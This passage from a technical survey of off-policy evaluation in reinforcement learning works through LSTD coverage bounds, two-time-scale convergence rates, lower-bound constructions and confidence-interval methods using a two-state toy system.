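At p = 0 the log contains only state 2, so the density ratio for state 1 is infinite. The value of state 1 is still easy to estimate, because the records from state 2 determine the shared weight. Around p = 1/2 the log covers both states in nearly the right proportions and the problem looks easy by the first three measures, but LSTD can't solve it reliably because A is close to zero. Linear coverage doesn't reflect this difficulty because the toy system isn't Bellman complete.

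The density ratios are also valid, but for a different estimator, one with a separate weight for each state. Amortila and colleagues show that C equals the mean square of the density ratio in that case. If the features sort states into groups, C equals the same mean square computed in a model whose states are the groups. Under Bellman completeness, C equals linear coverage. Earlier work had derived these three measures separately, so a single formula for all of them is useful. The formula also shows how much the shared feature increases C. At p = 0.52, giving each state its own weight lowers C from 268 to 1.26.

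### The LSTDQ bound

Amortila and colleagues prove their bound for LSTDQ, which they treat as an *instrumental-variable* estimator. Econometricians use such estimators when a regression's inputs contain measurement error.

If γ were 0, the value of an action would be its expected reward, and LSTDQ would be an ordinary regression of rewards on features. The error in the estimated starting value would be at most of order V_max × √(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀ log(1/δ)/n). The number of features doesn't appear in this bound because the regression has to be accurate only at φ₀, not in every direction.

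For positive γ, the expected reward is still a linear function of something:

expected reward = θᵀ(φ − γ × expected φ′).

The log contains only a sampled φ′ for each transition, not the expected φ′, so the input to the regression is noisy. Regressing rewards on φ − γφ′ despite this noise would give the biased residual-gradient method.

An *instrument* is a variable that is related to the input but not to the noise in it. The current features φ qualify because they are fixed before the next state is drawn. Multiplying the reward equation by φ and averaging over the log removes the noise and leaves Aθ = b. The method works badly when the instrument is almost unrelated to the input. A is the average product of the instrument and the input, so this happens near p = 1/2.

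The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Let u be the TD error of a recorded step at the correct weight θ*. Its average is zero for any given state and action, and its absolute size is at most 2V_max. Subtracting Âθ* from b̂ leaves the average of φu over the log, so

θ̂ − θ* = (average of φu) / Â.

The average of n such terms is of order V_max × √(Σ̂/n). Multiplying by φ₀/Â gives an error in the starting value of order

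V_max × √(φ₀²Σ̂/Â²) / √n = V_max/(1 − γ) × √(Ĉ/n),

where Ĉ is C computed from the estimated matrices. With m features, the same argument in matrix form gives

error ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √(Ĉ(m + log(1/δ))/n),

where ≲ hides a fixed constant. An analyst can compute Ĉ from the log, and the bound holds for any n. If Â turns out to be singular, Ĉ is infinite and the bound is empty. The extra m can be costly. With 100 features at 95 per cent confidence, m + log(1/δ) is 103 instead of 3, so the bound asks for 34 times as much data. In return, it covers every possible starting distribution at once.

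For a single starting distribution, Amortila and colleagues remove m from the main term and replace Ĉ with its true value C, which gives the formula at the start of this section. This version has a remainder that shrinks as n^(−3/4), and it applies only after a *burn-in* of about

n₀ = ((B² + σ_max(A)) / σ_min(A))² × log(m/δ)

transitions, where B is the length of the longest feature vector and σ_max(A) and σ_min(A) are the largest and smallest singular values of A. With fewer records, Â might be nearly singular by chance.

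Both versions assume that the features represent the target policy's action values exactly and that the transitions are independent draws. The second assumption rules out data from a behaviour policy that adapted to its rewards.

### How it compares with earlier bounds

Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under realizability and invertibility, LSTD's error is at most of order √(m log(1/δ)/n)/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the normalised TD matrix. This bound applies to the error averaged over the logged data, not to the error at a particular starting state.

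That difference matters when only part of the problem is hard. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of records from two copies of the toy system, one logged at p = 0.52 and one at p = 0.8, and gives each copy its own feature. The first copy makes σ equal to 0.0035 for the pooled log. But C is only 3 for estimating the second copy's value, twice the usual 1.5 because half the records are irrelevant. Amortila and colleagues adapt the earlier analysis to a given start, using a single power of σ. Their version replaces C with (1 − γ)²φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀/σ², which is about 600 here. They prove that C is never larger than this quantity and can be smaller by any factor.

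Perdomo and colleagues also give a bound for fitted Q evaluation, which replaces 1/σ² with a measure of how much errors build up from one round to the next. With one feature, this measure is 1/(1 − H²)², where H = 1 − A/Σ is the number that multiplies the error each round. Its square root, 1/(1 − H²), is 9 in the toy system at p = 0.2 and 140 at p = 0.48. Above p = 1/2 the bound does not apply, because fitted Q evaluation diverges. In the settings where earlier work had proved that fitted Q evaluation succeeds, the square root of the measure is never much larger than 1/(1 − γ).

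### What the bound gives for the toy system

Setting the unspecified constants to 1, and ignoring the remainder, gives a rough idea of how much data LSTD needs to estimate the value of state 1 to within a tenth of V_max at 95 per cent confidence:

| p | TD(0) | C | Transitions needed | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | stable | 0.88 | 26,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.48 | stable | 259 | 7.8 million | 410,000 |
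| 0.5 | no fixed point | infinite | no finite number | no finite number |
| 0.52 | diverges | 268 | 8.0 million | 430,000 |
| 0.8 | diverges | 1.5 | 45,000 | 2,900 |

Whether TD(0) converges is a poor predictor of how much data LSTD needs. At p = 0.8, TD(0) diverges, but the problem is fairly easy for LSTD. At p = 0.48, TD(0) is stable, but LSTD needs about 170 times as much data as at p = 0.8.

The burn-in looks longer than necessary. Based on the standard error given earlier for a thousand-step log at p = 0.52, about 14,000 steps would be enough to put A two standard errors from zero.

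The main figures are also rough, partly because they omit constants. For one feature, filling in the constants from Amortila and colleagues' proof of the computable version changes log(1/δ) to 8 log(2/δ). At p = 0.8, this raises the data requirement from 45,000 to about 440,000.

An estimate with an error of a tenth of V_max is also not very accurate, since that error is 4 here and the true value of state 1 is 5. Reducing the error to at most 0.5 would take 64 times as much data, or 2.9 million transitions even with the constants set to 1.

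However, the bound allows for TD errors of up to 2V_max, or 80, at the correct weights. As shown earlier, LSTD has no sampling error on the toy system. Amortila and colleagues note that they could have used the variance of the values instead of V_max, but kept V_max for readability. For a real log, the variance would be much more informative.

The theorem also covers a slightly different problem, in which each next action comes from the target policy and the features describe state-action pairs, so there are no importance ratios. The table uses state features, so every term in the average is multiplied by ρ. If the noise is equally large on every step, the variance then depends on the average of ρ²φ² instead of Σ, the average of φ². At p = 0.8 these averages are 11.6 and 2.67, so the ratios multiply the data needed by 4.3, to about 195,000 transitions. At p = 0.52 they double it, to 16 million.

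LSTDQ avoids this problem. With the action features used earlier, the unmodified toy system meets all of the theorem's assumptions except independent draws. C is 0.13 at p = 0.8, which requires 3,900 transitions, and 0.87 at p = 0.52, which requires 26,000. These features still fail at p = 1/3. Computing Ĉ does not require rewards, so an analyst can compute it for several sets of features and choose one before looking at any estimate of the policy's value.

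A small Ĉ doesn't show that the features fit. If they don't, the bound describes how quickly the estimate approaches a wrong answer.

### Coverage in a compressed system

The formula for C is hard to interpret directly, but it has a second form. Let M be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones in a linear regression over the log, with the next action drawn from the target policy. Starting from φ₀ and applying M repeatedly gives a sequence of predicted features φ₀, Mφ₀, M²φ₀ and so on. Their discounted average is

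φ_M = (1 − γ)(φ₀ + γMφ₀ + γ²M²φ₀ + …),

and C = φ_MᵀΣ⁻¹φ_M. This has the same form as linear coverage, with the true dynamics replaced by a linear model that sees only the features. Under Bellman completeness the linear model predicts the average next features exactly, so the two measures agree.

In the toy system, the next feature under the target policy is always 2. A linear model with one feature can only predict a multiple of the current feature, so it can't always predict 2. At p = 0.2 the best multiplier is 1.05, which makes the discounted average of the predicted features 1.75, close to the true average of 1.9. C is so large at p = 0.48 because the predicted average there is 28, although no feature in the system exceeds 2.

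At p = 0.8 the best number is 1.17. Multiplying it by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 1.05, so the series has no finite sum and this interpretation of C no longer holds, as is the case wherever A is negative. The formula for C still works because, like LSTD, it uses 0.1/(1 − 1.05) = −2 in place of the sum. Squaring −2 and dividing by Σ = 2.67 gives C = 1.5. A negative average feature doesn't describe where the policy goes, and neither did the negative density ratios that minimax weight learning found on this system. The mean square of those ratios over the log is also 1.5. Amortila and colleagues show that this mean square always equals C when the functions are linear and the data unlimited.

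The compressed system also gives a mild condition for good coverage. C is at most 1 if the series converges, some combination of the features is constant, and the average feature vector is the same at the start, over the log, and after one step of the target policy from the logged states. Earlier results of this type compared the full distributions of current and next states, but this one requires only their average features to match.

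### Rates for GTD2 and TDC

Error bounds for GTD2 and TDC depend on the number of steps t and the step sizes. Theorists analyse both algorithms as *two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, in which a slow variable θ and a fast variable w each follow noisy linear updates.

In *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, Butyrin, Rubtsov and colleagues (2025) credit Dalal and colleagues (2018) with the first non-asymptotic bounds for such methods. In those bounds, the mean squared error falls as t^(−2/3), where t is the number of steps. They assumed noise that averages zero given the past, and they needed extra projections to keep the weights from growing without limit. By 2019 a version with an additional log t covered *Markovian* data, in which each step starts where the last one ended. Two papers in 2020 improved the rate. Dalal, Szorenyi and Thoppe reached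 (log t)/t, and Kaledin and colleagues reached 1/t with Markovian data. Dividing the typical error by 10 takes 1,000 times as many steps at the t^(−2/3) rate and 100 times as many at the 1/t rate.

Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri (2024), in *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, then found the exact constant in front of 1/t. If the step size is α/t for θ and 1/t^0.75 for w, the mean squared error of GTD, GTD2 or TDC is

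L/t + a remainder of order m³/t^1.125,

where m is again the number of features. L matches the variance in the central limit theorem for these methods, so no analysis of the same algorithm with the same step sizes could improve it. Their result assumes a finite system that can reach every state from every other without falling into a fixed cycle, and it assumes that A and Σ are invertible. Unlike the earliest bounds, it needs no projection.

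The 1/t rate also requires α to be large enough. For GTD2 and TDC, α must exceed 1/(2λ), where λ is the smallest real part among the eigenvalues of AᵀΣ⁻¹A. In the toy system at p = 0.8, AᵀΣ⁻¹A is 0.0067, so α must be above 75. At p = 0.52, α must be above 13,400. With a smaller α, the method still converges, but more slowly than 1/t, which is why GTD2 was so slow with step size 1/t in the earlier calculation.

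Substituting the GTD2 and TDC updates into Haque and colleagues' formulas gives the same L for both, so near the solution the choice between them doesn't affect the leading term. With one feature, L is smallest at α = Σ/A², where it equals the leading variance of LSTD. In principle, GTD2 can therefore use data as efficiently as LSTD. But this α is 150 at p = 0.8 and about 27,000 at p = 0.52, and an analyst can't find it without estimating A and Σ, which is most of the work of running LSTD. Too small an α can greatly increase the mean squared error. At p = 0.8, α = 100 raises it by a third and α = 76 multiplies it by 19.

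The remainder is a more serious limitation, because it shrinks faster than the main term by a factor of only t^(1/8). If the two were equal at the first step, the remainder would still be a tenth of the main term after 100 million steps. Haque and colleagues don't know whether their bound on the remainder is tight, and the bound's constant depends on everything in the problem, including the starting weights. The exact L is therefore a good guide to very long runs, but it gives no firm guarantee for a log of realistic length.

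Markovian data increase the error less than one might expect. In general, L includes the correlations between the noise at different steps. These correlations vanish when the features fit the value function exactly, because the ratio-weighted TD error at the solution then averages zero from every state, whatever happened before, but they return when the fit is inexact. For LSTD, Perdomo and colleagues say that the rates for dependent data resemble those for independent draws, apart from a factor that depends on how long the past continues to affect the system.

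### From rates to a normal distribution

The shape of the error's distribution matters for confidence intervals, but a bound on the mean squared error doesn't describe it. The classical central limit theorems for two-time-scale methods show that the distribution eventually becomes normal, but they don't show how quickly. Butyrin and colleagues bound the gap after n steps, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and normal distributions assign to the same convex set, such as an interval. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) when the noise has mean zero given the past, and as n^(−1/6) for Markovian data.

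These rates are slow. With a constant of 1 and no logarithms, a million Markovian steps would guarantee only that each probability is within 0.1 of its value under the normal approximation, so a nominal 95 per cent interval might cover the truth 85 per cent of the time. This is an upper bound, so the true gap could well be smaller.

Butyrin and colleagues find that the normal approximation for the final weights improves as the two step sizes move further apart. For the average of the weights over the whole run, the approximation is best when the two step sizes shrink at the same rate. Their theorems assume bounded noise, and step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/t but faster than 1/√t.

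### Tables and multi-step returns

Averaging the weights is particularly useful for ordinary TD because it removes the need to tune α. Haque and colleagues prove that if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, the error covariance of the averaged TD weights has leading term A⁻¹ΓA⁻ᵀ/t for any α, as long as the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Here Γ is the covariance of the update noise at the solution, including correlations across steps. This is the best leading term such methods can achieve, and LSTD has the same one.

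The theorem applies to off-policy tabular TD, which has a separate weight for each state, because tabular TD is stable on any log that covers every state. It also applies to n-step TD, TD with eligibility traces and Retrace (an off-policy method that limits the importance ratios in its traces), because their updates have the same linear form. Each method has its own A, which must pass the stability test, and its own Γ, which contains the products of importance ratios.

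To compare these methods on the toy system, suppose every reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The leading terms then give the number of steps needed to estimate the value of state 1 with a standard error of 0.1:

| Method | p = 0.52 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTD with the shared feature, or GTD2 with the best α | 5.3 million | 65,000 |
| Separate weight for each state, averaged TD or LSTD | 26,000 | 73,000 |
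| Two-step TD with the shared feature, averaged | 42,000 | 620,000 |

At p = 0.52, two-step returns cut the amount of data needed more than 100-fold, because they move A from −0.011 to 0.288. At p = 0.8, the one-step A is already far enough from zero for LSTD, and the products of two ratios make two-step TD about nine times worse. Three steps need about as much data as two at p = 0.8, and four steps need 1.6 million. So the smallest number of steps that gives stability can also be close to the best number for accuracy.

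The separate weights do well in both columns, but only because there are two states. Amortila and colleagues point out that their bound, applied to a table, agrees with one that Yin and Wang proved in 2020 for problems with a fixed number of steps. The number of states doesn't appear in the main term of either bound. It appears in the burn-in and indirectly in C, since a log spread over many states has few records of each. If the target policy visits a thousand states equally often and half of them appear in the log at a tenth of that frequency, C is about 5.3. It would be the same for a million states, but a log of 100,000 transitions would then contain no record of most of them, and Â would be singular.

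Real problems with many variables need some assumption that relates the values of different states. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the action value is a sum of smooth functions of single variables, and that only a few of the variables matter. Its error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, and that number can exceed both the number of trajectories and the length of each. The bound shrinks if either the number of trajectories or their length becomes large, so a few very long trajectories can be enough. Many earlier guarantees required many separate trajectories, which a hospital may have but the operator of a single machine does not.

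## When no estimator can succeed with a feasible amount of data

The bounds so far limit the error of particular estimators. Another estimator may do much better on the same log, as a separate weight for each state did on the toy system at p = 0.52. A *lower bound* applies to every possible estimator. It shows that each one fails on some problem satisfying a given set of assumptions unless the log exceeds a certain size.

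No single problem is hard for every estimator, because one that ignores the log and always returns 10 is exactly right whenever the true value is 10. Proofs therefore use two or more systems with different values and nearly identical logs, as in the aliasing example.

In the toy system at p = 1, the log contains no Stay actions, so the data alone can't determine the reward for Stay. If the analyst also knows that the features can represent the true values exactly, those values are θ and 2θ. The transitions out of state 1 then require θ = −4 + 0.9 × 2θ, so θ = 5 and the reward for Stay must be +1. Realizability makes this otherwise impossible problem trivial, but it doesn't always help this much.

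### Realizability and well-spread features are not enough

Ordinary regression works well if the features can represent the answer and the logged features vary in every direction, so that no eigenvalue of Σ is close to zero. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether the same two conditions are enough to evaluate a policy over h steps. They made both conditions as favourable as possible. The m features represent the value function of every policy exactly, and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/m at each step, the highest possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. Even so, they proved that any estimator can need a number of records of order at least

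(m/2)ʰ

to come within a constant error of the true value with probability 0.9.

Their construction is easiest to follow with m = 8 and no discounting. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and every state has two actions. The first action leads to the special state of the next step, and the second leads to the next step's copy of the current state. Each of the eight ordinary state-action pairs has one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For the special state, the four features that belong to the first action equal ½ and the others equal 0.

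The log contains the eight ordinary pairs equally often at every step, but never the special state. The target policy starts in the special state.

In the log, only the last step has non-zero rewards. Each is +1 or −1, with an average of r₀. The special state's features add up half of four ordinary values, so at the last step it must be worth 2r₀. One step earlier, the first action leads from an ordinary state to this special state, so that action is also worth 2r₀, and the special state of that step must be worth 4r₀. (The special states have unrecorded rewards that make this true.) The values double with each step backwards:

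| Step, out of ten | Ordinary state, first action | Special state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | r₀ | 2r₀ |
| 9 | 2r₀ | 4r₀ |
| 8 | 4r₀ | 8r₀ |
| 1 | 512r₀ | 1,024r₀ |

The target policy is worth 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = 1/1,024. The logs from these two systems differ only in the last-step rewards, which are +1 with probability 0.5 in the first and about 0.5005 in the second. Telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes about seven million last-step records when there are ten steps, and about seven trillion when there are twenty.

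In general, each step backwards multiplies any error in r₀ by √(m/2). The number of records needed grows as the square of the accumulated factor, or (m/2)ʰ. With ten features, that is 5ʰ, the same rate at which the average squared weight grows under trajectory importance sampling on the toy system. Function approximation has therefore not removed the curse of horizon. Wang and colleagues note that fitting the values backwards by least squares gives an unbiased estimate here, but that its variance grows exponentially in h.

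The system has only 50 states when the horizon is ten steps. Giving each state its own weight wouldn't help, because the log has no records from the special states and only the features connect them to the other states.

A second construction in the same paper uses a log from a fixed policy, which is arguably more realistic than the first construction, whose log need not come from any one behaviour policy. It assumes realizability only for the target policy, and the number of records needed is still exponential, at least of order (m/2 − 1)^(h/2). In this version the rewards are deterministic and the transitions are random, so errors in either rewards or transitions can grow exponentially.

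### With discounting, infinite data can also fail

In *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) found a simpler and more extreme example with two states and one feature. The first state has feature value γ and leads to the second with no reward. The second has feature value 1, and the system stays there, receiving an unknown reward at every step. The data contain only transitions out of the first state.

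Two changes to the toy system at p = 1 turn it into the same problem: removing the cost of leaving state 1, and changing that state's feature from 1 to 1.8. If Stay gives a reward of R, the true values are 9R and 10R, which θ = 5R represents exactly. The TD error on leaving state 1 is

0 + 0.9 × 2θ − 1.8θ = 0

for every θ, so the log contains no information about R, however long it is. A and b are both 0.

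In the original example, Σ is γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, so the data look excellent by the usual standard for regression. Copying the two states extends the example to any number of features. Researchers often convert results between the finite-horizon and discounted settings by replacing the horizon h with 1/(1 − γ). The conversion fails here because estimation takes exponentially many records in the finite-horizon setting and is impossible even with infinitely many in the discounted setting. Amortila and colleagues left open whether this reflects a fundamental difference between the settings.

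### Good overlap is not enough either

In both of these examples, the log is missing a state that the target policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evaluation can be infeasible even when nothing relevant is missing. In their construction, no state-action pair is more than 16 times as common under any policy as in the log, and the analyst knows that the value function is one of two candidates. Yet the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The theorem, which confirmed a 2019 conjecture by Chen and Jiang, is about choosing a policy, but the same argument applies to evaluating one.

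The target policy first moves the system to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a reachable subset. The other intermediate states are decoys that no policy can reach. Reachable states lead to X or Y, and decoys lead to Z or Y. The system then stays where it is forever, with a reward per step of 1 in X and 0 in Y. The log covers reachable states and decoys equally, but contains no records that start in Z. Two versions of this system are very hard to tell apart:

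| | Half reachable | A quarter reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a decoy leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of intermediate records leading to X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the target policy at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The proportions of next states are identical. The reward in Z would reveal the answer, but it isn't in the log. Its absence doesn't violate overlap because no policy reaches Z. The reward in Z is also chosen so that decoys and reachable states have the same value. One candidate value function is therefore enough for each version, whichever intermediate states are reachable.

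Records from the start state identify some of the reachable states, and a second record from one of those states shows where that state leads. An estimator could use states that appear more than once, but repeats become common only after about √S records. The true requirement is probably higher than the cube root.

The proof covers logs of up to about S^(1/3)/20 records, which is only 500 records for a trillion states, so the theorem doesn't help much in choosing a sample size. The theorem matters because S can grow without limit while the density ratio, the horizon and the number of candidates stay fixed. If the states are continuous measurements that never repeat exactly, no finite log is large enough.

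This result is stronger than the 2020 bound because it holds even when the log covers everything any policy can reach, and it needs only three steps and two features. Foster and colleagues attribute the difficulty to *over-coverage*, the presence of misleading extra states in the log. If an analyst could delete these decoys, they could read the answer directly from the share of remaining records that lead to X.

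A behaviour policy couldn't produce that log, because it couldn't reach the decoys. For logs that policies can produce, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, proportional to the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(R/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)),

where R ≥ 64 is the limit on the density ratio. At R = 64 the second term is only 4, and at γ = 0.9 the third is about a thousand. The bound therefore rules out little unless the permitted shift, the horizon and the number of states are all large.

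### Why the positive results still hold

Foster and colleagues' construction violates an assumption of each positive result. Some bounds require Bellman completeness. When a quarter of the intermediate states are reachable and γ = 0.9, applying the system's one-step update to the other candidate value function gives 4.5 for reachable states and 1.5 for decoys. The output depends on which states are reachable, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible reachable subset. With 100 intermediate states, 25 of them reachable, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such subsets.

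Methods that learn a density ratio have the same problem. The true ratio is 0 on every decoy, so the candidate ratios must also include one for each possible subset. Another positive result needs only realizability and a stricter form of overlap, which limits every transition probability to a fixed multiple of the next state's share of the log. Z's share is 0, so the construction fails this condition too.

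The LSTDQ bound from the previous section requires A to be invertible. Suppose the two features are the two candidate value functions. Then the correct weights are (1, 0) in one version and (0, 1) in the other. A and b are the same in both versions because LSTDQ doesn't distinguish between intermediate states, so Aθ = b has two different solutions. A is therefore singular, which makes the feature-dynamics coverage C infinite.

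### Early experiments with pre-trained features

These lower bounds describe the worst problem that fits the assumptions, which may be much harder than the one an analyst has. In 2022, Perdomo and colleagues listed lower bounds for individual problems as an open question.

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, looked for the same growth of errors in six standard control tasks. For each task, they trained an agent interactively and used its final policy as the target policy. They took the features from the last hidden layer of the agent's value network, so the features should represent the target policy's value function at least approximately.

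Every log combined one million steps from the target policy with either 0.5, 1 or 2 million steps of random behaviour or one million steps from one of four worse policies. LSTD and fitted Q evaluation were run with five ridge penalties, and results were reported for the penalty with the smallest true error, which an analyst with only a log could not have identified.

Adding random data made LSTD less accurate on both tasks for which they reported its errors:

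| Simulated robot | Mean true value | Error, target data only | With 0.5 million random steps | With 1 million | With 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The largest errors are 5 and 20 per cent of the true values. Fitted Q evaluation sometimes did far worse, with an error above 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four worse policies. In 19 combinations, the error was larger than the difference in value between the target policy and the worse policy, so the estimate wasn't accurate enough to show which was better. Four of the five exceptions were on one task, HalfCheetah.

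The shift was mild as measured by the density ratio. At least a third of every log came from the target policy, so no state-action pair could be more than three times as common under that policy as in the log. Wang and colleagues point out that importance sampling with the correct weights would have had low variance. The logs therefore contained enough information, and the failures came from using the two estimators with these features.

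Part of the error could have come from the features fitting only approximately. However, Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 features that fitted exactly and with deterministic rewards and transitions. The error of fitted Q evaluation still grew exponentially with the number of rounds. Unregularised LSTD would have had no error there if A was invertible, so this failure was also specific to the estimator.

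Their analysis shows that fitted Q evaluation is safe if, in every direction, the average square of the next features under the target policy is less than 1/γ² times that of the logged features. In the toy system at p = 0.8, the ratio is 4/2.67 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.23. The condition holds only when the behaviour policy Returns less than 34 per cent of the time, or less than 2.7 per cent at γ = 0.99. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, since fitted Q evaluation converges on this system for p below 50 per cent in the first case and 4.1 per cent in the second. Even so, a shift that looks small can be too large for fitted Q evaluation when the horizon is long.

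These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks, simple tasks and only two estimators. Che and colleagues' 2025 tests were more encouraging for TD, but their behaviour policies were only noisier versions of the target policy.

### Which assumptions an analyst can check

Several assumptions can make the problem feasible again, but a log doesn't provide equally good evidence for all of them:

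| Assumption | Toy system at p = 0.8 | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | fails | violations in recorded states, but not that it holds everywhere |
| Low shift in the features | fails: 1.5, with a limit of 1.23 | an estimate of the ratio |
| Nearly on-policy data | largest density ratio 1.62 | the shift in actions, if μ is known; the shift in states needs a further estimate |
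| Small feature-dynamics coverage | C = 1.5 | an estimate of C |

One test of completeness is to predict the next features from the current ones by linear regression and look for groups of states where the prediction is wrong on average. The toy system fails this test at p = 0.8. The best linear prediction is 1.17 from state 1 and 2.33 from state 2, but the correct value is 2 from both.

Completeness can also hold partially. In *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Zanette (2023) assumes only realizability and measures how much of the Bellman error the features can't represent, for predictions close to the correct one. As a prediction approaches the true value function, this unrepresented part shrinks along with the whole error. Incompleteness therefore increases the data needed, but doesn't leave a permanent error as it does in earlier bounds. In the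 toy system, the share of the squared Bellman error that the features can't represent is zero on-policy, 92 per cent at p = 0.2 and 100 per cent at p = 1/2, where LSTD fails completely.

Estimating C seems the most useful of these checks, because it reveals the problem in all three lower-bound constructions. C is infinite in the two discounted ones. In the ten-step system, the eigenvalues of Σ don't reveal the problem, but the linear model's predicted features double at every step and the undiscounted counterpart of C is about 2.8 million, although no feature vector is longer than 1.

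Even a small C does not guarantee that the features fit states missing from the log, and in the ten-step system the answer depends entirely on the values of those states.

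## Confidence intervals, and how the estimators perform in tests

The coverage parameter and the lower bounds describe how hard an evaluation problem is. Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy also needs to know how far a particular estimate might be from the truth. On the toy system at p = 0.8, for example, trajectory importance sampling almost always gives 0 when the true ten-step value is 6.51.

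A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range computed from the log by a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95 per cent of the logs that could have arisen. The lower end usually matters most when deciding whether to deploy a policy. The 95 per cent figure depends on assumptions, which differ among the four main ways of building an interval.

### Concentration bounds

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by its trajectory's importance weight. Each product X is an unbiased estimate of the rescaled value, so an inequality that bounds a mean from a sample also bounds the value. Hoeffding's inequality, the best known, gives

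value ≥ average of X − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the failure probability, n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest X that could occur.

The trouble is b. In a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard control problem, b was over a billion, while the largest X in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. Thomas and colleagues therefore replace each X by Y = min(X, c). Cutting off the highest values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the value:

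value ≥ average of Y − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of Y in the sample. They choose c using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest, because the inequality requires a c that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to.

On the mountain car data, where X averaged 0.191, this gave a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the quantity being bounded can't be negative.

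Their second test used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, built from real data. The current advertising policy got 0.0765 clicks per 20-step visit history and the new one got 0.086, 12 per cent more. They needed two million trajectories to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new policy was better, and even then the lower bound on its clicks was only 0.077. Five million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. Collecting that many is feasible for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day but not for a hospital.

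Under strong shift, the lower bound is still valid but useless. In a log of a thousand ten-step records from the toy system, every X is almost certain to be 0, so the lower bound is the worst return possible from state 2, about −12.3. For the bound to rise above that, the log would have to contain about 21 runs of ten Stays, which would take about 200 million records.

### Bootstrapping

The *bootstrap* draws many samples from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. It uses the variation between resamples to estimate the variation between logs, and the resulting intervals are only approximate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says that concentration bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh showed in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that bootstrapping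 the weighted returns uses data more efficiently.

That approximation fails badly when the important records are rare. If a toy log contains no run of ten Stays, neither does any resample, and the interval is 0 to 0. If it contains one such run, the interval is 0 to about 190,000. Only the second interval contains the true value, 6.51, and about one log in ten thousand produces it, so the nominal 95 per cent interval has an actual coverage of about 0.01 per cent.

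### Normal intervals for TD and doubly robust estimates

One-step methods avoid the long products. For LSTD, the central limit theorem gives an approximate interval of

estimate ± 1.96 × √(φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΓA⁻ᵀφ₀/n),

where n now counts steps, φ₀ is the average starting feature vector and Γ is the covariance of the update noise. The analyst estimates A and Γ from the log. Suppose again that rewards in the toy system carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the value of state 1, a thousand steps give an interval of about ±1.6 at p = 0.8 and ±14 at p = 0.52. These widths reflect the real difficulty of the two problems.

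But the formula accounts only for sampling error around the TD fixed point. In the earlier misfit example with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.8, LSTD converges to 4.67 for state 1, whose true value is 5.1. With 65,000 steps, the interval is typically 4.47 to 4.87, and it contains the true value in about 1 per cent of logs. More data narrows the interval around 4.67 without correcting this error.

A doubly robust estimate has a similar interval, based on the spread of the correction terms (density ratio × importance ratio × TD error). Because the errors in v̂ and ω̂ multiply, each can shrink more slowly than 1/√n, but both must shrink. In the earlier example, where the estimate was 4.8 instead of 5, the interval is 4.8 ± 0.4 after 1,000 steps, but by 100,000 steps it has narrowed to 4.8 ± 0.04 and no longer contains the true value.

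Mehrabi and Wager's central limit theorem for their truncated estimator also requires the density ratio to have a finite mean square. Without this condition, the theorem does not justify an interval based on the usual standard error.

### Intervals that allow for a wrong model

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, build an interval that includes modelling error. The underlying identity holds for any weights ω̂, however wrong:

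v(s₀) = R(ω̂)/(1 − γ) + gap(v).

Here R(ω̂) is the average of ω̂ρr over the log, and the gap is

gap(v) = v(s₀) − (average of ω̂ρ(v(s) − γv(s′)))/(1 − γ).

If v is the true value function, v(s) − γv(s′) equals the reward on average under the target policy, so the two averages over the logged data cancel. The analyst doesn't know the true function, but can compute the gap for every candidate v in some class. If the class contains the true function, adding the smallest and largest gaps to the reweighted reward gives lower and upper bounds on the target policy's true value.

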